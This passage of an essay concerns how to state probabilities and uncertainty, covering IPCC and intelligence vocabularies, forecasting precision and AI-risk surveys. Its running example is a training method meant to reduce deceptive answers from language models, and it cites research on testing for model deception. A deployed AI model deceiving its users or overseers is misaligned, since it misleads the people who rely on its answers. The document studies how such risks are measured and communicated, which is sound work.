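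Adding a word to a numerical probability can make readers' estimates less accurate. Mandel and Irwin cite a 2016 study by Knapp and colleagues in which people overestimated the risks of a cancer treatment more when they read a word such as "common" with a figure such as "up to 1 in 10" than when they read the figure alone.

A reader who sees "likely (55–80%)" may also think the range describes the author's own uncertainty, when it only defines the word. If the training method's author believes the probability is between 70% and 75%, the official range makes that judgment look much vaguer than it is. Authors can put their own range in brackets instead, and the 2009 experiment suggests that readers will notice. One group in that experiment saw narrower ranges than the IPCC's standard ones and narrowed their interpretations to match. For "very likely", their ranges shrank from 23 percentage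 points to 11.

### Why organisations keep the words

The IPCC has been urged several times to express probabilities in numbers. In 2010 an outside review by the InterAcademy Council, a group of national science academies, recommended stating likelihood in numbers as well as words. The IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010) replied that the new guidance made the definitions more explicit, that reports would highlight them more often, and that authors should give more precise figures where possible. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors that a range such as 90–95% is preferable to a term when they have enough information. But the IPCC did not require a number beside every term, and it left the framework unchanged for its next assessment.

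Budescu (2016) repeated the recommendation in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, a paper for an IPCC meeting. He also wanted to replace the nested ranges with separate bands that match ordinary usage. His team had used American answers to work out better boundaries, then tested them on Australian and British answers. About 40% of interpretations matched the new definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. However, people interpret extreme terms moderately, so a scale that follows their intuitions has less room for the very small probabilities needed to describe rare events.

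PHIA keeps words because most intelligence judgments do not come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% could look too precise. Experience suggests analysts can get over this worry. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that added numbers to its terms between 2004 and 2011, writing for instance that a war was "very unlikely (1/10)". Staff resisted at first, partly because they thought percentages would look like scientific measurements, but they got used to the numbers. The head of the trial reported that the change drew more attention to the judgments themselves. The US Defense Intelligence Agency had already tried percentages in two of its main product lines in 1976, according to the CIA.

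Analysts may also ignore an official vocabulary. A commentator in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, calls the directive's scale restrictive and cumbersome, and thinks analysts seldom consult it. The commentator argues that much of their best work happens in emails and phone calls, and suggests simply telling a customer that something was "likely, and more than probable", although the directive treats "likely" and "probable" as synonyms.

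### A proposal for AI safety

In 2024 the writer Egg Syntax proposed that AI safety researchers adopt standard terms for probability, with the IPCC's scale as the default. The terms were mainly for position papers and other public writing, especially about risk. Egg Syntax argued that AI safety resembles climate science, because both fields are controversial and much of the disagreement comes from honest confusion. Egg Syntax added that the IPCC had used defined terms for about thirty years under hostile scrutiny, and that researchers would find it easier to agree on an existing scale than to invent one.

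The IPCC has long used its terms, but the experiments show that the public still misunderstands them, so long use is not strong evidence that a vocabulary works. A common scale could work better among researchers, who might learn it and correct each other, although the evidence on the weather forecasters gives reason to doubt this. No one seems to have tested a common scale on AI safety researchers or on the managers and officials who read their work.

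One objection is that the nested ranges overlap, which can mislead readers who assume that "likely" stops where "very likely" begins. Egg Syntax considered the overlap an advantage for discussing risk, since researchers more often want to say that something is at least 66% likely than that its probability is between 56% and 70%. For a narrower range, Egg Syntax would give the number. That is reasonable for a writer who knows the scale, but it doesn't help those readers.

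A more serious objection is that these vocabularies do not distinguish among very small probabilities. The IPCC's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers 0% to 1%, and the British "remote chance" covers anything up to about 5%. The directive's scale starts at 1%, so it has no term for anything rarer. An author could accurately call a risk of 0.5% per year "exceptionally unlikely", even though it is 50,000 times the limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case.

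Adding more terms would probably not solve this. Wintle and colleagues warn that people may struggle to distinguish or remember more than seven terms, and members of the public in the surgical study ran out of phrases for low probabilities. Egg Syntax acknowledged the gap and suggested using numbers for extreme estimates.

There is no clear sign that AI safety researchers have taken up the proposal. Anthropic's risk reports use "very low" and "low", which are not likelihood terms on any of the three scales. The IPCC uses both phrases for levels of confidence, which it tells readers not to interpret as probabilities. A developer that already uses these ratings would therefore have to change them or explain the difference if it adopted the IPCC's vocabulary.

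Shared definitions would be most useful in reports with many authors, such as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), because a large group could easily repeat the mistake of Kent's board. The UN's scientific panel on AI published a preliminary report in July and plans its first comprehensive one for 2027 (UN, 2026). If such a group defines its terms, the experiments support printing a number beside a term every time it appears, not only in a table at the front.

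Egg Syntax also agreed that giving the numbers is best more often than not, and proposed the standard terms for cases where words feel more natural. The training method doesn't seem to be such a case. Its author can write that it "will probably work (65% to 75%)", or leave out "probably", and the colleague won't need to know which scale the author had in mind.

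## Precision and the strength of the evidence

An author who writes "65% to 75%" instead of "probably" makes the likelihood clearer, but readers still can't tell whether the estimate rests on years of experiments or a single afternoon's work. A claim's probability, the strength of the evidence for it, and the precision of the estimate are separate matters. *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (Lewis, 2020) contrasts two 50% estimates that are equally precise and differ only in the evidence behind them. A tossed coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and hardly anything one could learn beforehand would change that. Someone asked whether it is before noon in a place they have never heard of might also say 50%, but a few seconds online would move their answer almost to 0% or 100%.

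### Rating the evidence separately

Intelligence analysts and climate scientists use "confidence" to mean a rating of the evidence, and these ratings have separate rules. Under Directive 203, American analysts base confidence on the logic and evidence behind a judgment, including the quantity and quality of source material, and on their understanding of the topic. To avoid confusion, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood term in the same sentence.

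IPCC authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement about it as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings into one of five levels of confidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to give the probability of an outcome only when confidence is high or very high. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should report only those two ratings, without a confidence level. A single promising run of a training method, which half the team distrusts, would fall into this category, so its author would give no probability. That may suit the IPCC, which can leave a question open until its next report, but a developer with a release date has to act on some view of the method's chances of working, even if no one writes it down.

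Readers easily mistake statements of confidence for statements of likelihood. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* points out that in casual speech, a fan who is "highly confident" that a team will win means that a win is likely. Official usage has added to the confusion. An older IPCC glossary, quoted in UUA's *Well Put That in your Pipe and Smoke It*, defined "high confidence" as about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. The IPCC dropped such numbers in 2010. In a 2017 report on Russian interference in the 2016 US presidential election, the CIA and FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". The report explained its likelihood terms but used none of them in its key judgments, so readers could only treat confidence as a rough probability.

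Even IPCC authors let the stated confidence level affect how they interpret a likelihood term. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, asked IPCC authors what range of probabilities they took "likely" and "very unlikely" to mean when a confidence level came with the term. Half of the ranges for "likely" with "high confidence" fell inside the IPCC's definition. With "medium confidence", only 18% did, because the authors moved their ranges towards 50%, apparently treating weaker evidence as a reason to give a less extreme probability. Under the IPCC's own rule, likelihood terms shouldn't appear with medium confidence, yet published reports call some outcomes very unlikely with medium confidence.

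A National Intelligence University research paper (2024) on American intelligence practice argues that probability and confidence are hard to separate because the same things, such as the quality of the sources, determine both how probable an event seems and how much confidence an analyst has in that probability. In its example about two invented countries, "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow" is plausible with moderate confidence, but saying "almost certainly" with low confidence is nonsensical.

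A person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow, weighted by the chance of each. If that average is higher or lower, they already expect to revise their estimate in that direction and should do so now. An analyst at 95% can therefore expect at most a 10% chance of dropping to 50%, even if every other outcome would raise the estimate to 100%. An analyst at 50% can be sure of ending up near 0% or 100%. A developer who puts a risk at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is a 30% chance that next month's tests will raise it to 1%, since that alone would make the average at least 0.3%.

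### How far the same 20% can move

*Resilience* is how little a probability is expected to move when new evidence or argument arrives. Researchers can measure it with the beta distribution, a standard tool from statistics. Suppose a researcher is unsure how often a method succeeds when applied to a new model. Beta(a, b) describes the researcher's belief about that success rate, and the probability of success on the next trial is a ÷ (a + b). Each success adds one to a, and each failure adds one to b.

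Beta(2, 8) and Beta(20, 80) both give 20%. The second is ten times as heavy, so the same results move it much less.

| Result of new trials | Starting from Beta(2, 8) | Starting from Beta(20, 80) |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 20% | 20% |
| One success | 27% | 21% |
| Five successes in five | 47% | 24% |
| Five failures in five | 13% | 19% |

The difference doesn't affect a single bet on the next trial, where both researchers should pay 20 cents for a chance at a dollar. It matters when someone can run more trials before deciding. If a developer will use the method only at 40% or above, five trials could change the decision under the first researcher's Beta(2, 8) but not under the second's Beta(20, 80), so only the first estimate gives a reason to run them. The difference also matters when several trials all have to succeed. The chance of five successes in a row is about 1 in 330 under Beta(2,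 8) and about 1 in 2,200 under Beta(20, 80), because Beta(2, 8) puts more probability on success rates well above 20%.

The statistical model assumes that all the trials are alike. Five successes on small models might be weak evidence about a much larger one. If so, the estimate for the large model should change far less than it does in the table.

### The case for exact numbers

People whose estimate could easily change with more evidence often blur it, turning 12% into "about 10%" or "fairly unlikely". Lewis thinks they should state the number they actually believe and say separately how resilient it is, meaning how little they expect further evidence to change it. Blurring loses information, and the loss can grow when other people use the figure. For example, rounding a 12% risk of famine to 10% makes every estimate multiplied by it a sixth too low. Readers also can't tell from the blurred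 figure how unsure the speaker is, since "roughly 10%" might or might not rule out 30%.

Lewis argues that a noisy estimate, such as 12%, can still be closer to the truth on average than its rounded version, 10%. A person torn between 10% and 15%, and leaning towards 10%, can sensibly say 12%. If a serious decision depends on those two percentage points, Lewis argues, that is a reason to improve the estimate rather than to dismiss the difference, and if nobody can improve it in time, the unrounded number remains the best guide.

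Lewis suggests two ways to express resilience. When the true value will become known, as with a person's height, the speaker can give a range that probably contains it. The probability of a single event has no such value, so the speaker can compare the estimate with a better-informed one, for example by saying "12%, but with another five hours' work I'd expect to move by 6 points." Someone can check this statement by doing the five hours' work.

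In one respect, Lewis overstates how much information rounding loses. Going from percentages to tenths discards half of the information if information is measured in digits, but the first digit is far more informative than the second. A listener who hears "12%" may also assume expertise before the speaker mentions the five more hours. Lewis accepts that a precise figure is sometimes a waste of words, as when someone going into town says they will be back in 13 minutes. Saying "roughly 12%" and then stating how far the estimate might move keeps most of the benefit of precision.

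### When no single number seems right

Some philosophers think that a person with thin evidence shouldn't have an exact probability to report. They represent such a person's beliefs with a set of probabilities, often a range such as 30% to 60%, and call this *imprecise probability*.

The argument against exact numbers starts from the premise that beliefs should be no more definite than the evidence warrants. A defender of exact numbers can accept this premise and still give an exact number, because a degree of belief describes the person, not the evidence. On this view, "40%" is the price, as a share of the payout, at which the author would buy or sell a bet, and a statement of resilience describes how well founded that price is. This reply assumes that the author has such a price, but many people who look for one find only that 20% seems too low and 70% too high.

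The next premise is that thin evidence cannot single out one number. If an author says 37%, nobody can explain why it isn't 38%. One reply is that the author can average across theories. If one theory gives the method a 30% chance of working, another gives it 50%, and the author weights them equally, the author should say 40%. The critic will ask what justifies equal weights, and there may be no good answer. But the ends of a range need justifying too, and it is no easier to explain why a range starts at 30% rather than 29%. At most, a range has the advantage that people can often defend rough limits when they can't defend a point between them.

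The argument also depends on people being able to act on a range, which is only sometimes possible. A funder who requires a 20% chance of success can support a method at 30% to 60% without a narrower estimate. A developer who requires 50% can't decide from that range alone, because it falls on both sides of the threshold. The developer could add a rule, such as relying on the method only if the lowest value is high enough. This is a reasonable way to make a release decision more cautious, but the developer could do the same with an exact number by raising the threshold.

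A range can also fail to show how fragile an estimate is. Suppose a researcher can't choose between Beta(2, 8) and Beta(20, 80) and keeps both. Before any trials, both give a 20% chance of success, so the range is a single point. After five successes in five trials, it runs from 24% to 47%. The researcher has learned something but become less definite, and couldn't have predicted this from the original 20% alone.

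In practice, the bigger problem is that a range such as "30% to 50%" is ambiguous. It might mean that the author's best estimate is 40% and would probably stay within the range after another week's thought, or that the author refuses to choose a number. An author who has a central estimate should therefore give it along with the range. One who doesn't can give the range alone, and the developer can then check whether the decision would be the same across the range.

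### Testing the charge of false precision

*False precision* is stating an estimate more finely than the judgment behind it can support, or in a way that makes it look better founded than it is. Concern about false precision is one reason PHIA uses words rather than numbers, and *Communicating Uncertainty* reports that the same concern makes some other experts reluctant to state their uncertainty. In a standard intelligence textbook, the author asks what separates a 6 in 10 chance from a 7 in 10 chance, other than greater conviction.

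Vague wording can also mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the plan about a 30% chance of success but told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report thought people would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as encouragement.

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether fine distinctions between probabilities make forecasts more accurate. The study used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. The 380 questions covered events such as elections and nuclear tests. The researchers gave each forecast a Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, so a 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36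 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. They then moved every forecast to the middle of a coarser band and scored it again. With three bands, anything above 67% became 83.3%.

The table shows how much the average error grew. "Superforecasters" are the top 2% of performers in each year.

| Coarser scale | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 203's seven terms | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6.1% |
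| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40.4% |
| Three bands, like confidence levels | 11.8% | 5.9% | 236.1% |
| Two bands, like "we judge that" | 31.4% | 15.0% | 562.0% |

The best forecasters lost the most accuracy, although their percentage losses look large partly because their errors were so small to begin with. For most people, using the directive's seven terms reduced accuracy very little. But the calculation assumes that readers take each term to mean exactly the middle of its official band, and the experiments on official vocabularies show that they don't.

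The results support fairly precise estimates, but not very precise ones. On average, a superforecaster's accuracy fell measurably when the team rounded estimates into fewer than about 11 bands, each roughly nine percentage points wide. When free to choose any number, forecasters gave three-quarters of their estimates in multiples of five. Lewis argues that rounding should never improve a forecast that contains real information, and would say that a loss too small to detect is still a loss. However, rounding forecasts below about 14% or above about 86% made the typical result for forecasters as a whole slightly more accurate, probably because many of them had been overconfident. A researcher who gives a safety method a 2% chance of failure should consider that they may be overconfident too.

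Friedman and colleagues also found that people benefited more from precision when they had an hour's training in probability or worked in a team. Education and skill with numbers made no clear difference once the researchers had accounted for accuracy. If that holds for safety researchers, a laboratory could teach the skill in a short course.

People in the study made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, and every question got a definite answer. This greatly limits how far the results apply to alignment, and the team says that its data cannot describe forecasts several years ahead. Tournament questions are more like "The method will lower deception on next month's benchmark" than "The method will keep a far more capable model honest." Nobody knows how many bands a researcher can usefully distinguish on the second kind of claim if they never find out whether they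 were right.

The Brier score barely penalizes errors in small probabilities. Stating a risk as 1% when it is really 0.01% worsens the score, on average, by about as much as saying 51% when the true probability is 50%, even though the first error overstates the risk a hundredfold. A good score in a forecasting tournament is therefore weak evidence of someone's ability to estimate the risk of rare disasters.

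### Are extinction probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor build on that weakness in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which argues that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They reason that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, so forecasters have to be able to show how they arrived at their estimates. They see only three ways to do so.

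One way to estimate the risk of extinction caused by AI is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but there are none. Another is to calculate the risk from a trusted theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones. No comparable theory covers technological progress and how people will govern it. That leaves personal judgment, on which people disagree widely. In a 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the risk by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among experienced forecasters, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other.

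Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good track record shows whose estimates of extinction risk to trust. They argue that skill at predicting elections need not carry over to extinction, and that ordinary scores barely penalize people who overestimate rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows every true probability and another who knows them too but never gives an estimate below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to tell reliably from their Brier scores which is better. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of extinction risk are too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to study its risks.

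The trillion figure depends on the design of the test. A test meant to catch someone overestimating rare events would include only rare events. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, the forecasts are in doubt, because there would be only about a 5% chance of that if they were right. So overestimating rare events is detectable in general. The harder objection remains that a good record on 300 other rare events might not carry over to this one.

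Critics have also pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be sure that it is small. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. That is also a judgment about probability, and it needs the same kind of support. They hold that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit freedom. This is a political principle, and someone who thinks that developers are imposing a risk on everyone else could place the burden on the developers.

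*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends probabilities as a way to see who predicts AI progress accurately and as a complement to scenario planning. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept part of this, since they don't object in principle to giving unique events a probability, they support forecasts of AI milestones, and they think forecasts may help companies with private decisions. For governments, they recommend policies that make sense across a range of possible risks and do some good even if the risk is negligible. This resembles acting on a set of probabilities, and it works as long as such policies are enough. If the risk were really 10%, they might not be, and a government would again have to ask how likely that is.

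Their strongest point is that a number has no authority without an account of the evidence and method behind it, and this applies to much more than extinction forecasts. The training method's author is better placed than someone forecasting extinction, because experiments can test at least some of the author's claims. But the further a claim goes beyond those experiments, the more the author's 70% resembles an extinction forecast.

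### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

An author may still fear that saying "70%, but I could easily be wrong" will sound incompetent. One contributor told Kause and colleagues that uncertainty statements had undermined the IPCC's findings with the public and the media, and that people often used the statements to dismiss the reports entirely.

*How to Communicate Uncertainty Without Losing Credibility* contrasts the fear that admitting uncertainty will make a speaker seem less competent with the hope that a strong grasp of the uncertainties will make them seem more competent. The research it summarises supports each in some situations, depending on the type of uncertainty and what the speaker says about it. For example, "I could easily be wrong" and "one more test could move this to 25%" may have different effects.

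No one appears to have tested this on AI developers or regulators. They may well be more forgiving than the public, since they bear the consequences if a confident claim is wrong.

### The author's answer with its evidence

The author of the training method can now give the colleague a fuller answer than "it will probably work". ODNI asks analysts to name, where appropriate, the signs that would change a judgment, and an author can attach numbers to them:

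"I think there's a 70% chance that the method will keep deceptive answers rare in our next model. It did so in two smaller models, but nobody has tried hard to break it, so that estimate isn't firm. Next month we'll train one of the smaller models further on other tasks and test it again. I think there's a 75% chance that the improvement survives. I'll raise my 70% to 85% if it does and lower it to 25% if it doesn't."

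The colleague can check that these figures are consistent. A 75% chance of ending at 85% and a 25% chance of ending at 25% average out to 70%, the author's current estimate. If the author had instead expected to rise to 95% or fall only to 60%, with the same chances, the average would be about 86%, and 70% would be too low.

A developer can also use the answer to decide whether to wait. A developer who needs at least 80% confidence before relying on the method should wait a month, because the test will probably settle whether the method meets that threshold. One who needs 90% will have to ask for a harder test, since even a good result on this one won't raise confidence that high.

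## What it means to say that an approach works

The author's fuller answer gave a 70% chance that the method "will keep deceptive answers rare in our next model". The colleague can check the arithmetic, but the claim is still vague. "Rare" might mean one answer in a hundred or one in a million, and "our next model" might be a minor update or a flagship that is a year away. The colleague can't interpret the 70% until the author defines both terms.

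Claims about the whole field are vaguer still. In January 2026 Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". Alignment researchers in an older AE Studio survey, reported in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, did not think the field was on track to solve it. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes a researcher who quit an AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough to keep AI under human control. These people may disagree about the evidence, or they may have different ideas of what a solution has to do.

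### Four claims behind one word

Someone who says that an alignment approach works could be making any of four claims.

| What "works" might mean | What it would mean for the training method | How people could find out |
|---|---|---|
| It lowers a measured failure in today's models | Fewer deceptive answers on a benchmark | Run the benchmark |
| It still does so in much stronger models | Fewer deceptive answers in a far more capable model | Wait for that model and test it |
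| It is enough for safe release | With the method and the other safeguards, the risk is below the developer's limit | Review the safety case, then watch what happens after release |
| It lowers the chance of catastrophe | Disaster is less likely than it would be without the method | Nobody can observe this directly |

Most experiments test today's models. Anthropic reports that in the experiments where AI agents devised training methods, the best method against deception also helped in a different kind of test, an audit made up of longer conversations. It remained effective on a model 4.5 times as large. That is some evidence about stronger models, but a developer's next flagship may differ from the tested models in training and abilities as well as size.

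Whether a method works well enough to release a model depends partly on what the model will be used for. Removing 99% of deceptive answers could be enough for a chatbot that recommends films but might not be for a model that runs a company's security, especially if the remaining 1% are the answers that matter most.

A method can lower the chance of catastrophe without lowering it enough to justify release. A method that passes every test could even raise the risk if the developer trusts it too much and drops a better safeguard. Researchers should also state how much a method lowers the risk, because a reduction from 5% to 4.99% still counts as lowering it.

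For each claim, the author should also say which model it is about, by when it should come true, and who will apply the method, since the author's own team may get better results than a developer in a hurry. The author should also say what the method is being compared with, because beating a model with no safety training is easier than improving on the training the developer already uses.

How much a method adds to others depends on whether they fail in the same situations. Suppose two methods each miss 10% of dangerous cases. If their failures are independent, using both misses only 1%. If they miss the same cases, using both still misses 10%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that many techniques plausibly share failure modes. Its examples include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers.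 A developer therefore can't tell from one method's benchmark result alone how much that method would add to the others.

### The clairvoyant test

To check whether a claim is clear enough, decision analysts imagine a clairvoyant who knows everything that will happen. The claim is clear enough if the clairvoyant could say whether it came true without first asking what it meant.

"The method will work" fails this test. The clairvoyant would know every answer any model will ever give, but would still have to ask which model the author meant, which answers count as deceptive, and how few deceptive answers would count as success. "The developer will report a deception rate below 2% on this benchmark when it releases the model" passes if the author has named the benchmark and the model.

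Even the clairvoyant can't check the claim that a method lowers the chance of catastrophe. If the world uses the method and no catastrophe happens, the clairvoyant still doesn't know whether one would have happened without it. More careful wording can make such a claim clearer, but doesn't solve this problem.

Forecasters also need an answer that people can discover. A clairvoyant could know that a model has been hiding its intentions for years, but other people might never find out. A *resolvable question* is worded so that everyone will later agree on whether the answer was yes or no. It therefore has to specify what people will observe, as well as what has to be true.

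### What surveys of researchers have asked

AI researchers' estimates of risk can vary widely when the claim isn't fixed. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, surveyed about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied (Bensinger 2021, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*). He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity didn't do enough technical safety research, and how likely it was that this would happen because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% for too little research and 30% for unintended behaviour, and individual answers ranged from about 2% to 98%.

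Bensinger had added notes to explain the questions, but respondents still interpreted them differently. One wondered whether a wonderful future that could have been even better would count as "drastically less". Another gave 15% for too little research, assuming that safety researchers would hand over a blueprint that AI builders might ignore, but would have said about 30% if the researchers built the AI themselves. A third gave 50% for unintended behaviour but said that a narrower interpretation would make it more like 15%. That change is larger than the difference between the two medians, even though the person's beliefs stayed the same. So some of the spread must reflect different interpretations, but we can't tell how much from the numbers alone.

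Social pressure may also have affected the answers. Bensinger warned that respondents knew that he worked at MIRI and that he considered the risk high, and that a recent online discussion might have influenced them. Pressure can push estimates down as well. A researcher who had answered a similar survey in 2020 recalled feeling odd about giving 65% to claims that respected colleagues would probably put at 10%.

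The survey shows that many people in the field in 2021 thought a lack of technical research could be disastrous. That gives funders a reason to support safety research in general, but it doesn't show which approach would succeed or how much another grant would help.

A much larger survey tested the effect of wording directly. In October 2023 Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those they contacted, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Each respondent saw one of three questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

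| Cause and time limit in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Extinction from losing control of advanced AI can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general, because it is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Yet the median estimate for it was twice as high, as it had been in 2022. The medians overstate the difference because people tend to choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%, but the means differ in the same direction. Naming a specific cause may have made extinction easier to imagine.

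The answer format also mattered. In another question, respondents assumed that AI would eventually outperform people at every task and divided 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. They gave an average of 9% to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction, little more than half of the 16.2% in the table, although the category is at least as broad.

When asked about timing, respondents collectively gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that every occupation could be fully automated by 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so it is hard to see why the dates should be 69 years apart.

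Grace and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was put. The lower estimates came from people who saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, before giving odds as "1 in X". AI Impacts, which runs the survey of AI researchers, replies in its *FAQ* that this effect has appeared only once, as far as the FAQ's author knows. The author also doubts that a researcher who means 0.0001% would write 5%, since 0% or 1% would be closer.

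The survey is good evidence that typical AI researchers don't dismiss the risk. The median was 5% even among respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so the figure isn't due to a few worried specialists. AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction rather than disempowerment. The survey also had no question about whether any safety method would reduce the risk. AI Impacts ran it again in 2024 and said in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but the 2023 answers still seem to be the latest available.

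Interviews let people explain what they mean, but McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* and found that they still often answered subtly different questions. Some told him his definition of human-level AI was bad and answered using their own. An interviewer who notices this can at least record the question the expert actually answered.

More recent polls show the same difficulty with alignment approaches. In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (June 2026), Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward asked whether "robust alignment" requires intervention during pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Tidmarsh explained that the term was deliberately vague so that people could include their own views about how hard alignment is. One respondent neither agreed nor disagreed, because robust alignment should work whatever the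 pretraining. Tidmarsh replied that this sounded like strong disagreement. An average that counts such a person as neutral doesn't measure what the group believes.

### Surveys without probabilities

Some surveys avoid probabilities. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how strongly they agreed with nine statements. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both. Someone could consistently hold both views by, for example, thinking that the risk is 2% and that others put it at 20%.

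Field found that some experts see AI as a tool that people can control, while others expect it to act as an agent with drives of its own. Asked to rate the statement that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.93 and safety researchers averaged 1.29. Only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship, so their average is a rough guide at best.

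Such results can help a funder understand why reviewers disagree. A reviewer who thinks that people can always switch off a deceptive model may consider a modest reduction in deception enough for release. Another reviewer could accept the same test results and still oppose release. Before asking for more experiments, the funder should ask both reviewers whether people could always switch the model off.

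*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to what a funder wants, because it ranks areas of research. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of the 515 invited researchers rated areas from a list of 105. They rated importance by how strongly they agreed that resolving an area's core challenges would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They rated tractability by how strongly they agreed that another $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. Both scales ran from 1 to 5, and the team multiplied the average ratings to get a "promise" score.

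No one can convert this score into a probability of success. The importance rating is conditional on researchers resolving the core challenges, and the tractability rating covers only progress. Neither measures the chance that progress will lead to a solution. For example, researchers could make measurable advances against deception every year without ever producing a method that is safe to rely on.

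The ranking is also fragile. The top area, on how abilities emerge as models grow, scored 21.25, but only three people rated its importance and four its tractability. If one of those three had given it a 4 instead of a 5, the area would have fallen to third place. O'Brien and colleagues also mainly invited people who had written key papers in the listed areas, and encouraged them to rate only areas they knew well, so it isn't surprising that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable.

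A funder can still use the list to decide where to look for proposals. Evaluating deception and related behaviour came third, which suggests that better tests for deception are worth considering. But the list doesn't show whether the training method in the running example will pass such a test, so the funder will have to ask the author.

### A question that can be settled

The author and the colleague could agree on this question:

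"On the developer's next flagship model, will the method at least halve deceptive answers on a held-out test run by outsiders?"

A held-out test is one that the people training the model have not seen, so they can't train the model to pass it. Using outsiders matters because the author and the developer both want a good result. "At least halve" replaces "rare" with something people can count.

The question still needs a few details before a clairvoyant could answer it:

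- **Model:** the first model that the developer releases as its flagship after today, if it does so before the end of 2027.
- **Who applies the method:** the developer's own staff, following the author's written instructions.
- **Comparison:** two copies of the model with the same training, including the developer's usual safety training, except that only one copy receives the method.
- **Deceptive answer:** an answer that contradicts what the same model says when it has nothing to gain by misleading anyone. The outsiders write the scoring rules before they see any results.
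- **Result:** yes if the copy with the method gives no more than half as many deceptive answers as the other copy.
- **No result:** the question is void if the developer doesn't try the method, or if the ordinary copy gives fewer than 20 deceptive answers.

The minimum of 20 makes it less likely that chance decides the result. If the ordinary copy gave only two deceptive answers, a change in one of them would be enough to halve the total.

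Voiding the question also turns the 70% into the author's probability that the method will pass if the developer tries it. The developer is more likely to try the method after encouraging early results, so this probability may be higher than the method's chance of success in general. A funder deciding whether to pay for the early work should ask separately how likely the developer is to try the method.

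An author who said 70% while picturing a small improvement over an untrained model might drop to 45% after reading the comparison. The drop would come from learning which claim they were supposed to be judging, not from learning anything new about the method.

### What a proxy leaves out

The new question is a proxy. The developer ultimately wants to know whether the method will keep much stronger models honest when they could gain by deceiving people, but the held-out test covers only one model and the situations its designers thought of. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Questions that people can settle soon may have little to do with the long-term risk, and the most relevant questions may take decades to settle.

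The author can say how much the proxy matters by giving two more probabilities. Suppose the author thinks that the method has a 40% chance of keeping much stronger models honest if it passes the test, and a 10% chance if it fails. With a 70% chance of passing, the overall probability is:

(0.70 × 0.40) + (0.30 × 0.10) = 0.31

So the author gives 70% to the proxy but only 31% to the claim the developer cares about most. A developer who heard only the 70% could easily believe the method was more than twice as likely to solve the larger problem as its author thinks.

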